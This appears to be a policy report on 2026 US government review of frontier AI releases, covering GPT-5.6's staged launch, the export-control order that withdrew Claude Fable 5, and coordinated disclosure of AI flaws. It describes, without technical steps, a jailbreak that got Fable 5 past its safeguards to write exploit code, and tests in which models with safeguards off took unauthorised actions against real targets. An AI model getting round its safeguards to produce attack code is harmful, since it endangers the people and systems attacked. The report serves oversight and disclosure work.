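The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went through the process before the framework existed. OpenAI showed the White House what the model could do before its planned launch in June. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that handles science and technology policy, then asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before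 asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

The request seems to have been made in conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that OpenAI told senior officials how it planned to comply, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to proceed without the agreement of more agencies. OpenAI had done what two White House offices wanted, but it still did not know whether that was enough.

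No agency published its reasons. An unnamed source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government wanted to be sure of the safeguards. The only detailed evidence came from the developer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version of the model found bugs in the software behind two web browsers, and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Readers could not tell whether government testers had found something worse or had drawn a more cautious conclusion from similar results.

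Quartz (2026) reported that the limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not reveal who they were or what kind of organisations they were. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described the procedure as sharing names with the government and getting feedback. Its public statement mentioned only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". But Altman had told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

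The government's list of records supports Altman's version. The 28 messages about trusted partners are emails and one letter from the Commerce Department, the earliest dated 25 June, the day before the preview. Bot Mutiny's summary describes them as identifying partners "cleared" for access before release. The list does not show which messages went to OpenAI, but at least some developers received written answers about particular customers.

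CAISI tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light" for general release. The model went on sale the next day, 13 days after the preview began. That is close to the 14-day review that companies had wanted, although officials had also seen the model before the preview.

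OpenAI announced that it had approval from government leaders, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Neither side has published the message that OpenAI took as permission.

Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the discussions but did not describe any of them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). They may have corrected dangerous flaws or been minor concessions to get the model released. Other developers could have learned from a short public description of the problems and fixes, even one without technical details.

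| Date (2026) | Message | Form, as far as known | Reasons given publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 24 June | Request to limit the launch | Talks with two White House offices, then a call from Lutnick | None officially; a source cited hacking ability |
| From about 25 June | Approval of individual partners | OpenAI supplied names; the government probably replied by email | None |
| 26 June to early July | Test results and suggested changes | Meetings, with OpenAI staff on hand in Washington | None |
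| About 7 July | "Green light" for general release | Unknown | None; the White House denied giving permission |

### Later models

Much less is known about reviews since the framework took effect. Altman confirmed that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, which it released in early September, and called the process "productive". He did not say how long the review took or what the government concluded.

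Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved American organisations only. The company wrote in its announcement, quoted in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The government therefore had some say in who could use the model after launch, but the announcement does not show whether Anthropic needed its consent.

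The last of the 28 messages about trusted partners is dated 17 September, nearly seven weeks after officials finished the framework. So the approval of individual customers was more than a temporary measure for GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had said in June that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

### The British institute's access

Anthropic had also withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

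Later that month, Politico reported that the National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official confirmed the request, saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. The White House also wanted time to secure American computer systems before the models reached foreign partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

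Officials could have settled months earlier how the framework would affect foreign governments. In May, a source told Axios that early American access might prevent companies from sharing models with allies who wanted to run their own tests (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). In August, it was still unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and neither Britain nor the EU commented when Axios asked (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the effect on foreign governments among the questions the framework left unresolved.

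The request fits the wording of the order, which gives the American government access to a covered model before "other trusted partners". In principle, Britain can still test the model second, but it has no time to do so before release if the developer launches as soon as the American review ends.

The institute still tested GPT-6 Astra before release, at about the time it had no access to Mythos 5.1. Either the American policy was less uniform than the official suggested, or OpenAI had submitted Astra early enough for both governments to test it. The institute could also keep studying models it already had. In July it had run hacking tests on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with key safeguards turned off, and counted 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

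The institute could not test Mythos 5.1 before launch. It may not have tested the three models of 22 September before launch either, though neither company confirmed this when ITPro asked. The institute can use any model on general sale as an ordinary customer, but it needs the developer's help to get a version without safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so even ordinary access depended on Anthropic and, apparently, the US government.

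On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Reuters asked the administration and both companies for comment and got no immediate response, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute later tested both GPT-6.2 Astra and the model behind Fable 5.2 in the autumn, which supports the report. The restriction seems to have lasted about six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The British government apparently never received a public explanation of why the restriction began or ended.

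The lost weeks could have done practical harm. UK AISI had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and no published evidence shows that CAISI would have found the same weakness. Two teams with different methods usually find more weaknesses than one team does. The American argument also has some force, because a model that can break into government systems is a risk whoever holds it, including an ally with imperfect security. A short, announced head start for American agencies would have met that concern with less disruption to British testing.

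### A voluntary programme or a licence?

The law supports the administration's view. No statute requires a developer to submit a model, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing and lists as one of the order's weaknesses that major developers might decline to take part. Developers had also been giving models to CAISI since 2024, under agreements that gave it no power to block a release.

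OpenAI called its limited launch voluntary and contrasted it with the order Anthropic had received. Developers can follow official advice without being threatened, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful, since it later delayed GPT-6 Astra over the model's hacking ability.

Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, and he called the change to a limited launch "bad news". In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Altman's post is some of the best evidence Conner gives. Two weeks before OpenAI's preview, the Commerce Department had shown with Fable 5 that it could force a model off the market.

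People with different politics have reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually objects to regulation, expected something "more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

Conner goes too far, however, in claiming that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had worked with the government to find flaws in Fable 5 before launch, and officials had raised no objection to the planned release. If so, Anthropic did not lose its model for refusing to cooperate. That arguably puts more pressure on other developers, because a company can cooperate, hear no objection and still lose its model. It would be sensible for a company in OpenAI's position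 to wait for explicit approval, even though the government denies that it gives such approval.

The clearest evidence that reviews are voluntary would be a developer that refused one, launched on schedule and suffered no consequences. No such case is public, but one could have gone unreported because companies don't have to disclose whether they took part. "Licensing in practice" is the more accurate description of what happened in June and July, based on the evidence from GPT-5.6. The government's messages about partners suggest the same is true of later models, but there is too little information to tell whether any developer would have launched sooner or more widely without the review.

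Developers might be better off with a formal licence. A law that created one would normally include published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a way to appeal. Under the present system, a developer can face a similar delay without any of these. The government has not identified a statute that authorises the review. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the review's legal basis, the only one the government listed was a draft executive order from 24 May, which it withheld. The White House's denial that it gives permission also makes a refusal harder to challenge, because a company would first have to prove to a court that the government had made a decision.

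## How a finding led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic received a formal written decision. On 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it not to give foreigners access to either model without a licence, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. About a day before the order, Amazon had told senior officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak.

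The table lists the main messages, with times in US Eastern Time.

| Date and time | Message | Form | What was missing or is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Anthropic tells the government that it will release Fable 5 | Several notices | Whether officials approved or merely did not object |
| Between 9 and 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic about the jailbreak | Not public | The exact date |
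| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells White House officials, then the Treasury secretary | Calls, and a report from Amazon | Whether the government had asked for the test |
| 11 June, evening, to 12 June, morning | At least five other companies contact officials | Calls | The companies' names and what they said |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Call | Details of the threat |
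| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Commerce imposes a licence requirement | Letter | Evidence, and conditions for lifting the order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access | Public statement by Anthropic | A date for the models' return |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | Letter | Which changes had satisfied officials |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Letter | Criteria for imposing them again |
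| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general use | Public announcement | Results of the government's tests |

### What officials knew before the launch

Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic has also claimed that the government explicitly approved the release (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Neither side has published a record of an approval. An official who read the notices and did not reply could truthfully deny approving the release, even if Anthropic sincerely took weeks of joint testing without an objection as consent.

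The US government had tested the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that US officials, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the Commerce Department's own review had revealed no significant concerns.

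Some officials already distrusted Anthropic for another reason. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites The Washington Post for this account. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so officials were considering them before Amazon found anything. However, people familiar with the matter told The New York Times that the NSA took no part in the decision of 12 June.

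### Amazon's report and the calls of 11 June

Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and has invested at least $13 billion in it. In the week of the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, which is the normal way to report a flaw.

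The government learned of the finding when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, according to two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger that hackers posed to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

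That warning seems to have had little effect on the decision, which applied only to Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that no other model was a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos.

In another version of events, officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) attributes this version to a source quoted by Politico. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security. If officials did ask for the test, they could have decided beforehand what Amazon should measure and which other models it should test for comparison.

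Several officials told The New York Times that an Amazon document explaining the problem was misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had found weaknesses by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

The other companies' calls are harder to assess because it is unclear whether they had found separate flaws or were passing on Amazon's finding. Separate flaws would have given officials more reason for alarm than the public record suggests, but if the companies were passing on Amazon's finding, officials may have treated one piece of evidence as six separate ones.

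### The 90-minute demand

Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of how 12 June began. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side describes a call at about 1 pm (1:15 pm in The New York Times) that gave it 90 minutes to remove both models because of a national security threat. By that account, the company had no earlier warning and received no details. The hours of persuasion may have followed the call, since the letter arrived four hours after it, but that doesn't fit well with "early Friday". Nobody has published a log of the calls.

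According to Politico's account, which Nolan summarises, Amodei argued during the talks that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, later wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". Someone familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first refused to act because it did not think the issue was real. People on Anthropic's side replied that the company had been happy to discuss the concerns and had never refused to resolve them.

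These accounts are less contradictory than they sound. In its public statement that night, Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and argued against recalling the model, so it very probably did decline to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Sacks put that demand together with a separate one, to repair the flaw, but the repair eventually took more than two weeks, so only withdrawal was possible that afternoon. Anthropic could have paused the model for a weekend while the two sides compared evidence. One source close to the government's thinking said that a pause would have prevented the episode.

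In its best-known complaint, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Officials have produced nothing to contradict this, but Anthropic had also heard from Amazon directly, and by that night it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It therefore knew roughly what the researchers had done, but not what harm officials expected from the flaw or what repair they would accept.

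### The letter, and why everyone lost access

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It required the company, until further notice, to get an individual licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, but Anthropic found no specific details of the concern in the letter.

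The order did not bar Americans from using either model. But American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreigners in the country, such as a French student in Boston or Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by disabling the models for everyone.

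(Some early reports suggested that foreigners with green cards would lose access too. The regulations exempt lawful residents, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but Anthropic could not identify them quickly either.)

Lutnick apparently expected this. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick back that night when he realised what the letter meant, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal. If this account is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to remove a product from the American market as well. That is a much more serious use of export law than a badly aimed restriction.

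The order had effects that a narrower one might have avoided. The EU received an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days (Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)). Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that export controls could also bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

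### Several reasons for one order

In the days around the order, officials gave different reasons for it. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps in a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Sacks wrote that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a source who said the administration also suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

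Each reason calls for a different response from Anthropic. A better filter might fix the jailbreak, but it would not strengthen the government's computers or reveal who had been using Mythos. On Friday night, Anthropic's engineers could not have told from the letter which problem to work on.

### A private letter under export control law

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The bureau has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter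 covering every foreigner in the world was new. Lutnick also relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had never used, according to an expert who spoke to Reuters.

The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers, and the user receives only an answer. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself mean the technology has been released. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

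Lutnick also cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to the whole world. The statute provides for consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that process in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access.

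Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework behind the government's case plausible on its face. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some cyberattack tools, so instructions that a model writes could arguably qualify. He added that a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop such answers, which the two sides disputed. Commerce could also argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. But the Harvard essay notes that the rules don't treat foreigners' access to ordinary compiled software as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

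Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call", he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). He named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. He also said that an "is informed" letter does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14409.

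Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with the known dates. Commerce had tested Fable 5 before launch without finding significant concerns, Bessent heard from Jassy on 11 June, and the letter went out the next afternoon. Any new evaluation before the letter must have been very quick. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention, but did not say whether it ran them before or after the letter. The department has not published the results.

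The first court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June and asked for an injunction (MLex (2026)). Anthropic complied with the controls and negotiated instead of suing. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which made an early ruling on the legal questions less likely.

### What later testing found

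Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Meanwhile, security professionals had asked the government to lift the order and commit to an open, scientific process for handling such risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* counted 54 signatories, and Reuters more than 80.

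Anthropic then repeated Amazon's tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same weaknesses as Fable 5. Anthropic also tested whether eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit, and all of them could. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence officers offers little protection, at least against the abilities shown in these tests.

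The company was testing a complaint against its own product, but Moussouris and the officials who criticised Amazon's document had reached similar views. The results are good evidence that Amazon had not extracted anything special, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have extracted by developing the same method further. It was reasonable for officials to worry about that.

Anthropic answered that it builds a safety margin into its filters by blocking many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past a filter usually reaches harmless material first. The company had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and judged that every jailbreak reported so far had stayed at the edge of it. That seems plausible, but the model had been offline for most of the three weeks since its release, so the absence of a worse result is weak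 evidence.

The new filter closed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards by stopping nearly every use of Amazon's technique. But Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same weaknesses in the tests, so the filter probably made little difference to what a user could learn.

CAISI's view is known only at second hand. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes insufficient, which led to further fixes. Both accounts may be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap. CAISI could have settled the matter with a short public report, but the White House had told it that same month to stop publishing.

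### The return in two stages

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June, this time to Tom Brown, a co-founder who had led much of the negotiation. He reported "significant progress" and removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

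The less protected model therefore came back first. This is easier to explain if officials cared mainly about who was using the model than if they cared mainly about the jailbreak, because they could check a list of known organisations but not the general public. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) says it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

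Agency heads approved the remaining changes one after another, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce had imposed and lifted the order without notifying the customers whose businesses depended on the models. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 was waiting for the government at the same time, could not see what Anthropic had agreed to.

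### Would a better exchange have kept the model on sale?

If officials had sent Anthropic a written finding at 1 pm on 12 June, stating what Amazon had shown, what harm they feared and what would satisfy them, Anthropic could have replied the same day that GPT-5.5 found the same weaknesses. It published that comparison that night. A written finding would also have required officials to choose among their reasons or list them all, including any suspicion about China. The later argument about who refused what would have been much shorter.

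A written finding can still be wrong. Amazon had put its concerns in a document that some officials thought was misleading. Someone in the government needed to test the claim against other models before acting on it, and CAISI was the obvious body to do so.

A shared measure of severity would have made that test useful only if both sides had agreed beforehand that a low-scoring flaw was no reason to withdraw a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by how much they add to what existing tools can do, and Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low. But the official who spoke to Axios was worried about the power of the underlying model and believed that anything at Mythos's level had to go through the administration first. A low score for one jailbreak would not reassure someone who believes this.

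A fixed deadline for Anthropic's reply might have made the most practical difference. A 72-hour deadline, counted from the afternoon call, would have fallen on Monday 15 June, the day Anthropic's specialists met Commerce officials anyway. They could have compared results while the model was still on sale. Three days would not have been enough to build the new filter, so Anthropic would have replied with an argument and a repair plan.

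A serious flaw can do great damage in three days, so any sensible rule would need an exception for flaws that justify immediate withdrawal, such as a universal jailbreak of a model this good at hacking. Officials in June apparently thought they faced such an emergency. A deadline therefore depends on some prior agreement about how severe a flaw must be to qualify for the exception. Without one, officials will simply invoke it.

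The government had no deadline either. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice" and gave no standard for ending it. If officials had been required to renew the order with written reasons after a week, for example, they would have had to explain on 19 June what was still wrong. No existing evidence suggests that this would have endangered anyone.

None of these measures would have removed the hostility between the two sides. One source told Axios that Anthropic and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages", and officials interpreted a technical argument about a narrow jailbreak as a failure to take them seriously. Better messages also would not have settled whether export law covers a chatbot. The R Street Institute complained that the government had published no criteria and had not acted against GPT-5.5. It saw the order as a tool that any future administration could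 use against a company it disliked.

The episode may also make people less willing to report flaws, because reporting even a modest one could take a product off the market within a day. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might become less open with the government.

### What Anthropic promised

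Anthropic announced four sets of commitments on 30 June:

- **Testing before release.** When a model substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, selected government partners will get earlier access to both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the appropriate officials, and share the new safeguards so that the government can test them. Officials will see its reports on malicious users before publication. It will also join the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
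- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for official tests.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers towards voluntary rules for security and evaluation.

The second commitment most directly addresses what went wrong in June. Under it, if Anthropic had judged Amazon's finding significant, it would have told officials itself, with its own assessment, perhaps before Jassy mentioned the finding on a call. But the commitment sets no deadline beyond "quickly", and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. It considered this one minor, so it might not have reported it even with the commitment in place.

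The promises were also one-sided. The government did not promise to show Anthropic its evidence, reply within a set time or warn the company before acting again. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three shorter commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for that decision and provided no hearing or appeal.

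Anthropic depends on the government's opinion of its conduct, and has few written standards to judge it by. On 2 September Lutnick said at a public event that the administration now trusted the company. "They've done what we asked", he told an interviewer in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

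## How outsiders report flaws in released models

Officials heard about Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 in a phone call. Software security has a more orderly procedure called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and everyone else after an agreed time for repair. Researchers, developers and the US government are now trying to adapt this procedure to AI models.

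### How coordinated disclosure works

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* with the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. According to the guide, a company should start by publishing a policy on where researchers should send reports, what a report must contain and which kinds of testing are off limits.

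When a report arrives, the company acknowledges it within a set time, such as two to three business days. It then confirms that the flaw exists, judges how serious it is and writes a fix. The guide recommends showing the fix to the researcher, who can check that it works. Finally, the company releases the fix and publishes a description of the flaw. The description includes a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

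The researcher normally keeps the flaw secret until then, but only for a limited time, because a company with no deadline could leave its customers exposed for years. The guide also warns that a long silence may not reduce the risk, since criminals may find the flaw themselves, and that a secret is more likely to leak when many people know it. If a company does not respond, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the company, even if no fix exists (CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*).

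From 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw. If a company released a fix in that time, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw fixed on day 47 and published on day 77. For flaws that attackers were already using, companies had seven days instead of 90.

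Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI has made these periods too long. Attackers with AI models find the same flaws sooner and can work out an attack from the fix almost as soon as it appears. Project Zero therefore dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026 and will shorten the main period in two steps. Three days later Anthropic, whose models find many flaws in other people's software, announced shorter limits too. The table draws on Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

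| Who publishes, and when the rule applies | Time for the company to fix the flaw | Extra wait after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, since November 2026 | 90 days | None |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | None |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 45 days |
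| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |

Anthropic gives companies less time to fix serious flaws. Google's Project Zero sets the same deadline for all flaws, because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw, though it does affect how much damage they can do once they find it. Some companies told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the flaws Google reported before worse ones reported by other people.

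Anthropic's new limits cover flaws that it reports to others, but generally not flaws that outsiders report to it. A researcher who finds a jailbreak of Claude therefore cannot rely on the 30 days that Anthropic gives other companies.

### Why AI models are a harder case

Developers train their models on similar data and build them in similar ways, so a trick that works on one model often works on others. A researcher who reports the trick to only one developer leaves the other models exposed, but reporting it to every developer means filling in several forms and letting more people learn it.

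AI flaws are also hard to repair completely. A programmer can usually correct faulty code, but a jailbreak exploits behaviour that the model learned in training, and a filter against it may miss a reworded version or block honest users. Sometimes the best available response is a warning. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a public trial of flaw reporting on OLMo, an unusually open language model. During the trial, the organisers changed the model's documentation to rule out using it for legal advice, a use linked to two recorded incidents.

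When a flaw has no full repair, it is hard to decide when to publish it. Publication warns users and companies that build on the model, but, as the OLMo trial's organisers recognised, it also gives attackers a guide to flaws that nobody has adequately fixed. Developers that run a model on their own computers have an advantage over ordinary software companies, because they can update its safeguards for all users at once without anyone installing a fix. Downloaded copies of a model may never get the repair.

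People also disagree more about what counts as a flaw in a model than in other software. Almost everyone would call it a flaw if a web page could take over a browser. Whether it is a flaw for a chatbot to explain a well-known attack depends on the developer's policy, and reasonable people would write that policy differently.

### A standard report and a centre to pass it on

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) found that people mostly reported harm from AI ad hoc, and proposed a version of the software procedure for AI in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues at MIT, Stanford and other institutions developed the idea further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises their three proposals.

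They first proposed a standard report form, modelled on those used in software security, that would include the details a developer needs to reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. Researchers who use the form would follow good-faith rules, such as not harming users and respecting their privacy.

They also wanted developers to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. Many developers' terms forbid outsiders to probe their models. A tester looking for jailbreaks behaves much like a criminal, so the developer may ban their account, which can end the project. OpenAI switched off its automatic bans for UK AISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, but independent researchers cannot count on the same exemption.

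Their most ambitious proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw and keep a public record of how the developers responded. Longpre said that without one, researchers either email the developer and hear nothing more about the flaw, or post it on social media to shame the company.

A year later, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

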